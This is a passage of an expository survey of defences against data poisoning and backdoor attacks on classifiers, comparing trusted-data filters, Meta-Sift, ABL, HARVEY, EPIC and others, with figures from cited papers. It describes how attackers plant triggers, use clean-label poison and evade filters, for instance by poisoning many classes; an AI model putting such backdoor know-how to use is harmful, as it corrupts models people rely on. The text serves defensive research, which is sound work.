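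The successful attack puts nearly all its poisoned points in one place. This shifts one centroid sideways and tilts the line between the two centroids. The second test then measures distance in the wrong direction, so points far outside the original limits pass.

With poison at 5% or less, though, the realistic filter still worked on both datasets, so the circularity is most harmful when the attacker controls a lot of data. Knowing the clean distribution was not always enough either. On a set of 25,000 film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even against the oracle. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker many ways to do harm while staying close to the centroid.

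These experiments concern linear classifiers on fixed features and don't test backdoors. The oracle also has far more information than any real defender. A small trusted set used alone gives a poor estimate of the centroid. Suppose a defender has 30 trusted photographs, each described by 2,048 numbers, as the dogs and fish were. If those numbers were independent with standard deviation 1, the average of the 30 would typically miss the true centroid by √(2048/30), or about 8.3.

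### What a few verified examples add

A large untrusted dataset can supply the precision that a small trusted one lacks. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) calls this setting semi-verified learning. The defender has k points verified to come from the distribution of interest and n untrusted points, of which an unknown fraction α are drawn from that distribution and the rest are arbitrary.

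When α is one half, the untrusted data alone isn't enough to identify the honest distribution. The attacker can add an exact copy of it, shifted so that, for example, 500 numbers cluster around 0 and 500 around 10. No statistic computed from this data can show which cluster is real. An algorithm can still narrow the answer to a short list, here "0 or 10", and a single verified point at 0.3 is then enough to choose 0.

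Charikar and colleagues prove that if the data's variance is at most σ² in any direction, a list of roughly 1/α candidate means is enough to include one within a constant multiple of σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. This requires n to be at least d/α, where d is the dimension of the data. The defender then needs on the order of log m verified points to choose among m candidates, because each extra point cuts the chance that a given wrong candidate fits better than the right one by a constant factor. In some prediction problems, one verified point is enough.

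The same theorem also supports the opposing view. If at least 51% of the data is honest, the list has one entry and the defender needs no verified points, although the guarantee is rough because the error stays on the order of σ no matter how much data there is.

They also show how a defender without verified points might imitate having some, by drawing k untrusted points at random and treating them as verified. If a fraction α of the data is clean, all k points are clean with probability about α^k, so about (1/α)^k draws should include one clean set. With 10% poison and k = 30, that takes only about 24 draws. But each draw gives a different candidate answer, and the defender has no way of knowing which one to trust.

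A more recent paper, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025), shows how to get a far more accurate answer from few trusted points. For data that follow a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, a longer list can bring the error down to any chosen e. The number of trusted points needed grows like log²(1/α)/e⁴ and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, whereas an estimate from trusted data alone would need more points as the dimensions increase. But the method needs far too much untrusted data for anyone to run it, so the result only shows what is possible in principle. If the constants hidden in the theorem were all 1, then with a quarter of the data honest and e = 0.5, the list would have about 2,200 entries and the number of untrusted points required would have more than 900 digits.

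### Learning how much clean images vary

Practical filters use trusted images for more specific purposes, such as measuring how much clean images normally vary, so that they don't flag an unusual but clean picture of a bird as poisoned.

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced both a new attack and a defence against it, called SCAn. Unlike an ordinary backdoor trigger, the trigger in this attack works only on images from one source class. The attacker adds marked planes labelled "bird", as before, along with "cover" images, such as marked cars and ships with their correct labels. The network then has to learn that the mark means "bird" only on a plane, so the marked planes keep more of their ordinary features and blend in better.

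SCAn treats each representation as the sum of an identity, shared by the whole class, and a variation, such as pose or lighting. It assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class, much as different people smile in similar ways.

1. Pass the trusted images through the suspect network and estimate the covariance of the variation, S.
2. In each class of the full dataset, fit one centre to all the images, then fit two centres and assign each image to one of them.
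3. Measure how much closer the images are to their centres with two than with one, with S defining distance.
4. Flag any class where this improvement is far larger than in the typical class.

Two centres always fit better than one, so step 3 relies on S to discount the directions in which clean images already vary. The defender estimates this covariance from trusted images, whereas SPECTRE has to recover a similar one from contaminated data.

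On a dataset of German road signs, at a setting that caught 95% of the classes under this attack, activation clustering also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, while SCAn flagged 0.15%.

Tang and colleagues used 10% of each dataset as trusted data in their main tests, but they found that 0.3% was enough. For the road signs, this would be about 120 images across 43 classes, or fewer than three per class. So few images can be enough because the shared-variation assumption lets every class contribute to one estimate of S. That assumption is plausible for faces and road signs, but less obviously so for a dataset with classes as different as "ship" and "frog".

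The attacker can also raise the amount of trusted data the defender needs by poisoning more classes. With 1% trusted data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when eight or more had their own triggers. It needed 18% of the dataset, or about 7,000 images, to handle 21 poisoned classes out of 43. If more than half the classes are poisoned, step 4 has no clean majority to compare against, although by then the model's accuracy has visibly dropped.

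### Setting the threshold

Every filter must use its scores to decide which examples to remove, and a threshold calculated from suspect data has the same problem as the three-deviation rule. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses clean images both to describe each class and to set the threshold. It targets triggers that differ from one image to the next, so that the poisoned images share no visible pattern.

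The Beatrix method measures how features occur together. A layer produces many feature maps, each recording where one feature appears in the image. Beatrix multiplies every pair of maps position by position and adds up the products, which gives a large total when two strong features appear in the same places. The totals form a table called a Gram matrix. Beatrix repeats the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, which emphasises the strongest ones.

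A layer with 512 maps yields 131,328 totals at each power. Thirty clean images are too few to estimate how so many totals vary together, so Beatrix treats each total separately. For each one, it records the median over the clean images of the class and the typical distance from that median, and accepts any value within ten times that distance of the median. An image's score is the average amount by which its totals fall outside their accepted ranges.

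To set the threshold, Beatrix repeatedly holds back some of the clean images and scores them against the rest. The defender can then choose the value that 95% of held-back images fall below. This controls the false positive rate directly, without an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, although a 95% threshold would discard about 2,500 clean images from CIFAR-10.

Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class and found that eight were still enough to identify which class an attacker had targeted. Picking out individual poisoned images is harder with so few clean ones. Only one or two of 30 images lie in the top 5%, so the threshold depends heavily on which clean images the defender chose.

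### A training test the attacker did not plan for

Defenders can also use trusted images in training. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier filters for training a network on the poisoned data as usual and then relying on it to separate poisoned from clean images. The separation can be weak when there is little poison, and an attacker can deliberately suppress it. But the attacker can't control what the defender does with the data, so the defender can train a network solely to expose the poison.

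Their method, Confusion Training, trains the backdoored network further on batches from the suspect dataset and on batches of trusted images with random wrong labels, which get much more weight. The wrong labels destroy the link between how a bird looks and the label "bird", but not the link between the grey pixel and "bird", because no trusted image contains the pixel. By the end, the network gets most clean training images wrong but still classifies the marked planes as birds. The defender removes the images whose given labels the network still predicts.

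The wrong labels change at every step because the network could otherwise memorise them. They also exclude the true label, which pushes the network's accuracy on clean images below chance and so reduces false positives. The defender repeats the process, each time dropping the images the network fits worst, so the remaining set contains a growing share of poison.

Confusion Training needs between 250 and 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10. The images don't need labels, because a backdoored network still classifies ordinary images well enough to label them. This makes the trusted set easier to assemble than SCAn's or Beatrix's.

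Qi and colleagues caught at least 96% of the poison in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and never discarded more than 3.5% of the clean images. On an unpoisoned dataset they discarded 2.2%. The method is less dependable than those figures suggest, since Yang and colleagues later recorded several attacks in which it caught nothing.

They also prove that a defender who makes the best choice of training procedure does at least as well as one who trains normally. This result adds little, because normal training is one of the choices.

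### SCR: subtract what clean images can explain

SCR, the detector of Yang and colleagues, uses clean data both to build its references and to set its threshold. It compares each image with its own reference, a blend of trusted images. A bird photographed from behind, on grass, may be far from the average bird but still resemble a blend of several trusted ones. No such blend contains the attacker's trigger, so whatever the trigger adds should appear as a difference between the image and its reference.

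For the class "bird", with 30 trusted images, the steps are these.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset and record the representation h of every image, including the trusted ones.
2. For each suspect bird, find the blend of trusted birds that comes closest to it. The weights αⱼ can't be negative, must add up to 1, and minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖². The last term discourages the blend from relying on one or two images.
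3. Subtract the blend to get the residual, r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ.
4. Model the residuals of the class as two bell-shaped groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u, and estimate u. An odd but innocent bird may leave a large residual, while poisoned images should leave residuals that point the same way.
5. Do this for every class and compare the lengths of the shifts. A class goes on to the next step only if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the typical distance from the median.
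6. In each class that remains, score every image by how far its residual extends along the shift, s = r · u/‖u‖.
7. Rebuild each trusted bird from the other 29 and score it in the same way. Remove every suspect image that scores above a threshold set from these 30 scores.

The threshold in step 7 is the mean of the trusted scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty of a small sample, and is based on a target false positive rate of 1%. With 30 trusted images, the multiple is 2.5.

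Yang and colleagues tested versions of SCR that each had one part changed. Each cell below gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, averaged over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets. CIFAR-100 is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |
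| Average of all trusted images instead of a blend | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.0% | 44.4% / 0.0% |
| Average of the five nearest trusted images | 80.1% / 0.4% | 88.4% / 0.0% | 65.6% / 0.0% |
| Single nearest trusted image | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Length of the residual instead of its extent along the shift | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.0% | 25.5% / 0.0% |
| No class screening | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

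The custom blend clearly matters, because with only the nearest image as a reference, the residual would probably be mostly differences between two ordinary birds, which would hide the trigger.

The last row matters most for the circularity argument. The threshold is set entirely from trusted images, with a target of 1% false positives, yet without class screening the filter flags about half of the clean data. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR still fits u, the direction along which it scores images, to the suspect residuals. Even in a clean class, it will find some direction in which those residuals happen to extend, and they will score higher along it than trusted images that weren't used to choose it.

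Class screening solves this by comparing classes with one another, so it needs most classes to be clean, whereas other filters need most examples within each class to be clean. This is an improvement because an attacker needs far more poison to take over half the classes than to take over one. SCR assumes a single target class and leaves attacks with several targets to future work. On the three clean datasets, it correctly flagged no classes and removed nothing.

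#### Fewer references

Yang and colleagues varied the number of trusted images per class from 3 to 50. Detection was poor with very few images, improved steadily, and levelled off at around 30. Beyond that, extra images mainly reduced false positives.

They give two reasons for the poor results: a handful of images can't cover the variety in a class, and it is too few to calibrate the threshold well. The second problem gets worse quickly as the number of trusted images falls. The multiple in the threshold formula is about 3.0 standard deviations with ten images, 4.1 with five, and 8.0 with three. With three images per class, a defender knows so little about the normal range that the filter removes a poisoned image only if it is extremely unusual.

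#### After retraining

The retrained networks gave the attacker's answer on 0.5% of marked images for CIFAR-10 and about 0.1% for the other two datasets. Their overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy achieved with a perfect filter.

The loss was larger in the target class. Accuracy there was 93.0% on CIFAR-10, against 95.3% with a perfect filter. On CIFAR-100 it was 86.3% against 89.9%, and on Tiny ImageNet 85.8% against 88.2%. SCR removes some clean images from the class it suspects, which could explain the loss. But these figures are noisy. On Tiny ImageNet, the perfect filter beat training on the original clean dataset by six points in that class, which is unlikely to be a real effect. Each class there has only 50 test images, so a single image changes the accuracy of any one run by two points.

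### How many trusted images, and from where

Thirty references per class means 300 images for CIFAR-10, or 0.6% of the dataset, and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, or 6%. A dataset with 1,000 classes would need 30,000. The number of references grows with the number of classes, regardless of the dataset's size, and someone has to check that each one is clean.

Other defences need from 100 to 10,000 clean examples on CIFAR-10, according to Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*, who consider the larger numbers impractical. Clean-label poison looks normal, so each image needs careful inspection, and the work grows in proportion to the number of images. Han and colleagues point out that an inspection thorough enough to certify clean images will probably also find some poisoned ones, which other methods discard.

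Their alternative, SAGE, uses 20 CIFAR-10 images verified as clean, two per class, and two verified as poisoned. It compares each suspect image with these 22 and takes a vote weighted by similarity. SAGE removes the image if the two poisoned examples receive at least half the weight. Against three attacks on single inputs, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average while discarding no more than 2% of the dataset.

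How evenly the clean images were spread across classes mattered more than how many there were. With an equal number from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images in one set of tests. When Han and colleagues picked the clean images without regard to class, it wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200. If no trusted image shows a frog, for example, the filter has no clean frog image to compare ordinary ones with.

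SAGE also keeps the attacker from influencing the representations, and does so more completely than SCR, because its network trains only on CIFAR-100 and not on the suspect data. But the defender must trust the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100. The network also never learns to amplify the trigger, which may be why SAGE did less well against backdoors, where the attacks still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time after filtering. And a defender can use SAGE only after finding two poisoned images, so it can't help with the hardest question, which is whether there has been an attack at all.

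Tang and colleagues expect developers to already have some clean images for testing their models, while Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take photographs with their own cameras. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they resemble it closely, but an attacker who reached the training data may also have reached them. The attacker can't reach the defender's own photographs, but these may differ from the collection in lighting, framing or sharpness. Semi-verified learning assumes that the verified points come from the same distribution as the honest data, and the defender's photographs may break that assumption. In SCR, for instance, the difference between the cameras could give every clean bird image a residual pointing in the same direction, which the method treats as a sign of poison.

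## The case that clean examples can be found inside the poisoned set

Trusted images could come from the suspect training set itself, as well as from test images or the defender's own photographs. Most of the set's images are presumably clean, so a defender who could identify a few hundred clean ones with near certainty would have a trusted set that matches the rest of the data. *Meta-Sift* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) calls this task the data sifting problem.

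### A small subset, with almost no room for error

Sifting is easier than filtering in one respect. Filtering requires a decision about every image, including odd clean ones and faintly marked poisoned ones, while sifting can skip any image that is in doubt. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset with 45,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones. Picking out a tenth of the clean images should produce far fewer errors than picking out a tenth of the poisoned ones, because clean images are much more common. Most defences that rely on trusted images need fewer than 1,000, which is 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

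But mistakes do more harm when choosing a trusted set than when filtering. If a filter misses ten of those 5,000 poisoned images, they will probably be too few to create a backdoor, but ten poisoned images in a trusted set could ruin it, because the defender judges all the other data against that set. With one detector that Zeng and colleagues tested, a single poisoned image in a trusted set of 100 was enough to do this.

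Choosing at random doesn't work. With 10% poison, a random draw of 1,000 images is clean less than once in 10⁴⁵ tries.

Using a filter in reverse, to keep the least suspicious images, is not much better. Zeng and colleagues used Tran and colleagues' score to choose 100 images from a class in which a third of the images carried an ordinary backdoor trigger, and 24 of the 100 were poisoned. Against Shafahi and colleagues' clean-label attack, with 10% of the class poisoned, 13 of the 100 were poisoned, slightly worse than chance. Another score measured distance from a typical image of the class, reconstructed from the trained network. Against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, all 100 images chosen with this score were poisoned. Narcissus designs its trigger to push images strongly towards the target class, so the poisoned images probably looked more typical than the clean ones.

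### How Meta-Sift splits the data

Meta-Sift looks for a way to split the dataset so that a network trained on one part has a high loss on the other. The loss, which training reduces, is high when the network gives an image's label a low probability.

Suppose the 4,750 birds and the 250 marked planes labelled "bird" are split into two parts. If all the planes are in the second part, a network trained on the first part has no examples with the grey pixel. It will classify the planes as planes, so their loss will be high. If half of the planes are in the first part, the network will learn to associate the pixel with "bird", and the loss on the other half will be low. The best split therefore puts all the poisoned images in the same part.

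Let D be the dataset, B the part used for training, θ the network's weights and L(θ, z) the loss on example z. The outer problem is to choose the split:

B* = argmax over B of Σ L(θ*(B), z), summed over z in D but not in B.

The inner problem is to train the network on B:

θ*(B) = argmin over θ of Σ L(θ, z), summed over z in B.

B must contain equal numbers from each class and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data, where ε is an upper limit on the poisoning rate. The size condition is needed because a network trained only on poison would also do badly on clean images, so a high loss alone doesn't show which side of the split is clean. With ε set to one half, B is the majority, which Meta-Sift assumes is clean.

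An exact solution would mean training a network for every possible split. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the choice between "in" and "out" with a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each image, which gradient methods can adjust a little at a time:

maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) Lᵢ(θ*), where θ* minimises Σ vᵢ Lᵢ(θ).

CIFAR-10 would still need 50,000 weights, so a small network with about 100 nodes computes each image's weight from its loss. The search then only has to find a good way to convert losses into weights. The weights start near 1 and training stops early, so most images keep high weights even though this version no longer enforces the size condition.

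The classifier and the small network together form a "sifter", which needs only two passes through the data. The first is ordinary training. In the second, each batch of images goes through three steps.

1. Update a temporary copy of the classifier, using the current weights.
2. Adjust the small network according to the losses after that update.
3. Update the real classifier with the new weights.

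Zeng and colleagues train five sifters from different random starting points. Each sifter assigns weights to the images in a copy of the dataset in which every image has been randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. They expect clean images to keep high weights under these changes more reliably than poisoned ones. They average each image's five weights and keep the highest-weighted images in each class. On CIFAR-10, this took about 500 seconds, compared with 5,411 seconds to train an ordinary network.

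The distortions come late in the procedure, but Meta-Sift finds far fewer clean images without them. In a test with an ordinary backdoor and 5% of the data poisoned, one sifter could select 1,550 images with no poison among them, and five could select 5,170. Without the distortions, Meta-Sift could select only 280, too few for a defence that needs 1,000.

### A perfect record on 1,000 images

Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10, a set of road signs, a set of faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The attacks changed labels, images or both. In all 59 combinations of attack and dataset, the selection contained no poisoned images.

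This is strong evidence for the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had poisoned between 10% and 33% of one class, or 20% of the whole dataset. If 100 images were chosen at random from a class with 10% poison, about ten would be poisoned, and the chance that all 100 were clean would be less than 1 in 30,000. Further tests with as little as 1% of a class poisoned also produced no errors, but they are weaker evidence, because at 1% a random choice of 100 images would be clean more than a third of the time.

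Meta-Sift reliably finds clean images across attacks only when it selects a small share of the dataset, about 5%, which is too little to train a good classifier. These images are useful mainly as a trusted set for other defences. The table shows how four such defences performed with them against BadNets, an ordinary backdoor attack.

| Defence and measure | Known clean images | Random images from the poisoned data | Meta-Sift's selection |
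|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisoned images caught | 89.3% | 44.9% | 88.5% |
| MNTD: score for recognising backdoored networks (50% is chance) | 99.2% | 47.3% | 99.5% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repairing the network | 18.8% | 62.7% | 16.4% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repairing the network | 12.6% | 96.6% | 10.7% |

Three of the four defences did slightly better with Meta-Sift's selection than with images known to be clean. Zeng and colleagues suspect this is because Meta-Sift favours images that are consistent with one another. That could be a drawback for filters such as SCR and Beatrix, because thirty unusually typical bird images would understate how much clean bird images vary, and the filter might then discard many clean ones. The tests did not include any filters of this kind.

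### When poison is common, or looks clean

Meta-Sift relies on most of each class being clean. With 40% poison it made no errors on CIFAR-10. With 50% it failed against every attack, and 12% to 32% of the images it selected from the attacked classes were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues consider such attacks impractical, because an attacker would need to control 200 million of the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, a well-known image model. But that figure is for half of a whole dataset, and half of one class can be very little data, as the example of 251 images in Tiny ImageNet showed.

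The method also assumes that poison shifts the distribution of the data, so that a network trained on clean images does badly on poisoned ones. To test this, Zeng and colleagues altered poisoned images until a network trained on the clean ones fitted them well, which cut their average loss from 5.1 to 0.0015. Meta-Sift still selected no poison. In two of the three attacks, however, the alteration also made the poison nearly harmless. The success rate of Narcissus, for example, fell from 100% to 5.8%. The BadNets result is better evidence because that attack still worked 88.9% of the time.

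They also altered the poisoned examples to fool five sifters they had already trained. Those sifters then selected only poisoned examples from the target class, but new sifters trained on the altered data selected no poisoned ones. An attacker would therefore have to anticipate how the poison changes the sifters' training.

### The bottom of the ranking

A later test seems to contradict the perfect record. In evaluating SAGE, Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking to filter 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of which were clean-label poison. Discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images removed 24 to 105 of the poisoned ones on average, depending on the attack. Discarding 1,000 at random would have removed about ten. On Tiny ImageNet, the filter caught 3.3 of 250, barely more than the 2.5 expected by chance.

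Both results can be true, because the top 1,000 images can be free of poison while the poison is scattered through the other 49,000. Images with high losses should rank lowest, and some clean images have high losses because they are hard to recognise, such as a bird half hidden by a branch. A clean-label poisoned image may fit its label quite well, so it can rank in the middle.

Meta-Sift's ranking is therefore a poor filter on its own, at least for clean-label attacks. Pal and colleagues add that a defender using it to find all the poison would need to know the poisoning rate to decide where to set the cutoff.

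### Images that a network learns too quickly

Other methods also need little or no trusted data, because they track how a network responds to each example during training. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 method, uses how quickly the network learns each image. A grey pixel is easier to learn than all the ways a bird can look, so the loss on marked images drops abruptly early in training. Gao, Bai and colleagues explain in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* that ABL isolates a few images with the lowest early losses, trains without them, and then makes the network unlearn them.

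Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) works well against triggers that networks learn quickly. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested it against six attacks, most of them with 10% of the dataset poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with their larger network, ABL cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 7% in five cases, but only to 56% against WaNet, which warps images slightly instead of adding a mark. On Tiny ImageNet, it did nothing against a trigger blended into the whole image, and average accuracy across the six attacks fell from 57% to 47%.

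Selecting images by their loss early in training can also pick out mostly poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues tried this loss as a sifting score, taking the images with the highest losses to be the cleanest. When an attacker gave 20% of the images random wrong labels and added no trigger, about 90% of the selected images were mislabelled. A network has great difficulty fitting a wrong label when there is no trigger to learn, so these images kept high losses and were selected as clean.

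Gao and colleagues propose adaptive splitting, which treats a low loss as a sign that an image is clean. ABL's network trains on everything and quickly learns the trigger, whereas theirs starts from ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean and uses the remaining images without their labels. Their network therefore has little chance to connect the trigger with "bird", so a plane image that carries the trigger and is labelled "bird" has a high loss.

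Adaptive splitting therefore does need a trusted set, but only 100 images for CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that these seed images could come from a different dataset. The clean pool grows by ten low-loss images per class every five passes, and later expands to include the half of the dataset with the lowest losses. By then the remaining images are a mix of poisoned and hard clean examples, both of which have high losses.

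To separate poisoned images from hard clean ones, Gao and colleagues copy the network and train the copy for one pass on the full dataset, labels included. In their BadNets example, the loss on poisoned images fell to zero during that pass, while the loss on hard clean images fell much more slowly. The method then discards the copy, selects the images whose loss fell least, and adds them to the clean pool. They report that it outperformed earlier defences against six attacks. Poisoned images that a network learns slowly would defeat the selection step, because the method would mistake them for hard clean images.

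### Groups that don't help each other

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, compare groups of images instead of single ones. Training a network to recognise birds doesn't help it to label marked planes "bird", or vice versa.

Let E(S | T) be the expected error on a set S after training on a random fraction, typically a quarter or a half, of S and T combined. Let E(S) be the same error when the training images come from S alone. T is incompatible with S if adding it doesn't help:

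E(S) ≤ E(S | T).

Suppose that every subset of the poison is incompatible with every subset of the clean data, and vice versa. Jin and colleagues prove that the smallest of the subsets with the lowest possible error E must then be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. If it were mixed, removing one kind of data would leave a smaller subset with an error at least as low. A defender could therefore remove one pure group after another until no data was left.

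Nobody can check every subset, so their algorithm approximates the search. It trains on a random part of the current set, ranks the whole dataset by loss, and keeps the images with the lowest losses. It repeats these steps, keeping a smaller share each time, then sets the final group aside and starts again on the remaining images.

To identify the clean groups, the algorithm trains a network on each group, and that network votes for every other group in which it classifies more than half of the images correctly. Votes from larger groups carry more weight, and a group counts as clean if the votes for it represent more than half of the dataset. This step relies on clean groups making up most of the dataset.

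The defence reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. On CIFAR-10, against small-patch triggers that made the model misclassify images from one class as another, it succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios. The best of three earlier defences, which included spectral signatures and activation clustering, succeeded in five. CIFAR-10 accuracy after cleaning was around 91%, two percentage points lower than with unpoisoned data.

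The defense became less reliable as the amount of poison increased. Hayase and colleagues found the opposite for spectral signatures. The defense succeeded in 50 of 55 scenarios at a 5% poisoning rate, but in only 36 of 55 at 20%. Larger triggers, such as a copyright sign stamped on the image, were the hardest to defend against. On CIFAR-10 at the 20% rate, the defense stopped one of eight such attacks.

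The premise held on average, since adding poison lowered accuracy on clean images in every poisoned dataset Jin and colleagues measured. But the theorem requires it to hold for every subset, and clean-label attacks come close to breaking that condition. Adding clean-label poison raised accuracy on the attacked class, because the poisoned images were real members of it. The method still stopped 41 of 45 of these attacks, but poison that does more to improve accuracy on clean images should be harder to separate.

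### Poison with an isolated gradient

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) mainly addresses attacks on single inputs. Its method, EPIC, examines each example's gradient, which describes how the loss on that example changes with the network's weights. For an attack to get one particular fish classified as a dog, the poisoned images must together push the weights in the same direction as that fish would if it were labelled "dog".

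Small alterations can achieve this with only some images. In a set of 500 poisoned images, 8% were responsible for the attack's success on a network trained from scratch. The share was around 90% when the defender retrained only the last layer, where there are fewer numbers to match. Each effective image starts from a different picture and approaches the target's gradient in a different way, so early in training its gradient doesn't resemble those of its class or of the other effective images.

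Every few passes through the training data, EPIC picks 10–30% of the images as representatives, drawn from each class, and assigns every image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative with no other image assigned to it. Against gradient matching, a leading attack on networks trained from scratch, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, while the network's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%.

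Han and colleagues later found that, against the same type of attack, EPIC dropped about 20,000 of 50,000 images, including fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. Random removal of as many images would have caught about 200. Yet attack success fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. This fits the theory's prediction that ineffective poison forms large clusters that EPIC leaves alone. But discarding any 40% of the data might weaken an attack, and a comparison with random removal would show by how much.

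The evidence from Tiny ImageNet conflicts. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman report that EPIC cut another attack's success rate from 40% to zero on ten poisoned datasets, while Han and colleagues found a rate of 30% both with and without EPIC on 20 datasets. EPIC should also fail if an attacker can make the effective images' gradients cluster. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a great deal of computation, but they leave open whether an attacker could do it by choosing the starting images carefully.

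### A network trained to be backdoored

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a defender who wants to split the whole dataset into clean and poisoned examples should model the poison. Because a trigger is much easier to learn than the ordinary task, their method, HARVEY, trains a network to learn the backdoor and as little else as possible. Confusion Training has the same aim but needs trusted images to make the network unlearn the ordinary task, while HARVEY uses only the suspect data.

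1. Train a network briefly on everything and take the half of the dataset with the lowest losses. This half should contain most of the poison.
2. Train a new network on that half, then make it unlearn the other half by raising its loss there.
3. Mark an image as suspect if the new network gives its label a probability above one half. Continue training on the half of the suspects with the lowest losses, and repeat the unlearning and splitting.
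4. After the last round, the suspects still include many clean images from the target class. Use the reference network from the first round, which still knows something about ordinary images, to recover them.
5. Train the final network on everything that is not suspect.

The loss in these steps is C(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label and C is a constant. The loss always falls between 0 and C, so C/2 is a natural place to split the data, and the defender doesn't need to estimate the poisoning rate.

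Across six attacks, two datasets and three networks, HARVEY always removed at least 98.5% of the poisoned images, and attack success afterward never exceeded 2%. It also discards many clean images. In one BadNets test on CIFAR-10, it removed all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones, though accuracy fell by only half a point.

Most of these tests used 10% poison, which gives the first step many poisoned examples to find. One exception was a clean-label attack on Tiny ImageNet that poisoned all 500 images of a single class, or 0.5% of the dataset. HARVEY caught 99% of them, and attack success fell to zero. But this left only about five training images in the target class, so the network could hardly have learned to predict that class.

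HARVEY depends on its first split. If a network learns the poisoned images no faster than the clean ones, the lowest-loss half won't contain a disproportionate share of the poison, and each round will train on the mistakes of the one before. The same could happen on a dataset with no poison, where the network would specialise in whichever clean images are easiest to learn and mark those as suspect.

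## The case that poison cannot be detected without assumptions

Every method so far assumes something about how clean and poisoned examples differ. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can avoid this, because nothing in a dataset distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature such as a beak or a patch of grass.

### What robust statistics takes for granted

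Many filters borrow from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from data that someone has partly corrupted. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the clean data, such as that they follow a bell-shaped distribution. In the earlier example of 900 numbers around 0 and 100 numbers at 10, the median-based filter correctly removed the 100 only because we assumed that the clean numbers had a single centre. If the numbers were midday temperatures, 900 from winter and 100 from spring, the same filter would delete the valid spring readings.

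Charikar and colleagues explain why corrupted data can be manageable when the goal is to estimate something like an average. The bad data either resemble the good data, in which case they can shift the answer only a little, or look very different and form a separate group. This reasoning fails for backdoors, because a few hundred ordinary-looking images can let the attacker control the model.

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs of birds, for example, so there is no way to prove that a given photograph doesn't belong to it.

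### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate the point with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats and left the labels alone. Networks trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is an unusual picture, but its label is correct. If honest photographers had supplied the same pictures, the dataset would contain the same link between hats and cats, and a filter that sees only the data would have to treat both cases alike. (The pasted hats look only somewhat realistic, so a filter might catch the editing. Khaddaj and colleagues expect that better image tools would remove this clue.)

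An attacker may not need to change the data at all. The "tennis ball" class in unmodified ImageNet already makes networks respond so strongly to tennis balls that adding a small one to a photograph of something else can change the answer to "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Such a picture does show a tennis ball, but the ball still acts as a trigger, and most definitions of a backdoor would include it. Whether an example is poison depends on who put it there and why, and that information is not in the pixels.

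### Backdoors that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 downloaded, normally trained models for accidental backdoors, meaning fixed changes to the input that reliably produce the same wrong answer. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong class on 93.8% of 50,000 test images. In another model, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of film reviews.

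Tao and colleagues attribute these triggers mainly to the composition of the training sets. But they found the triggers by searching finished models, and the training set may contain no images with the patch. A filter would then have nothing to remove. Their results show that a backdoor in a model doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data. The tennis ball is better evidence for the claim that poison looks like ordinary data, because the photographs responsible for it are in the dataset.

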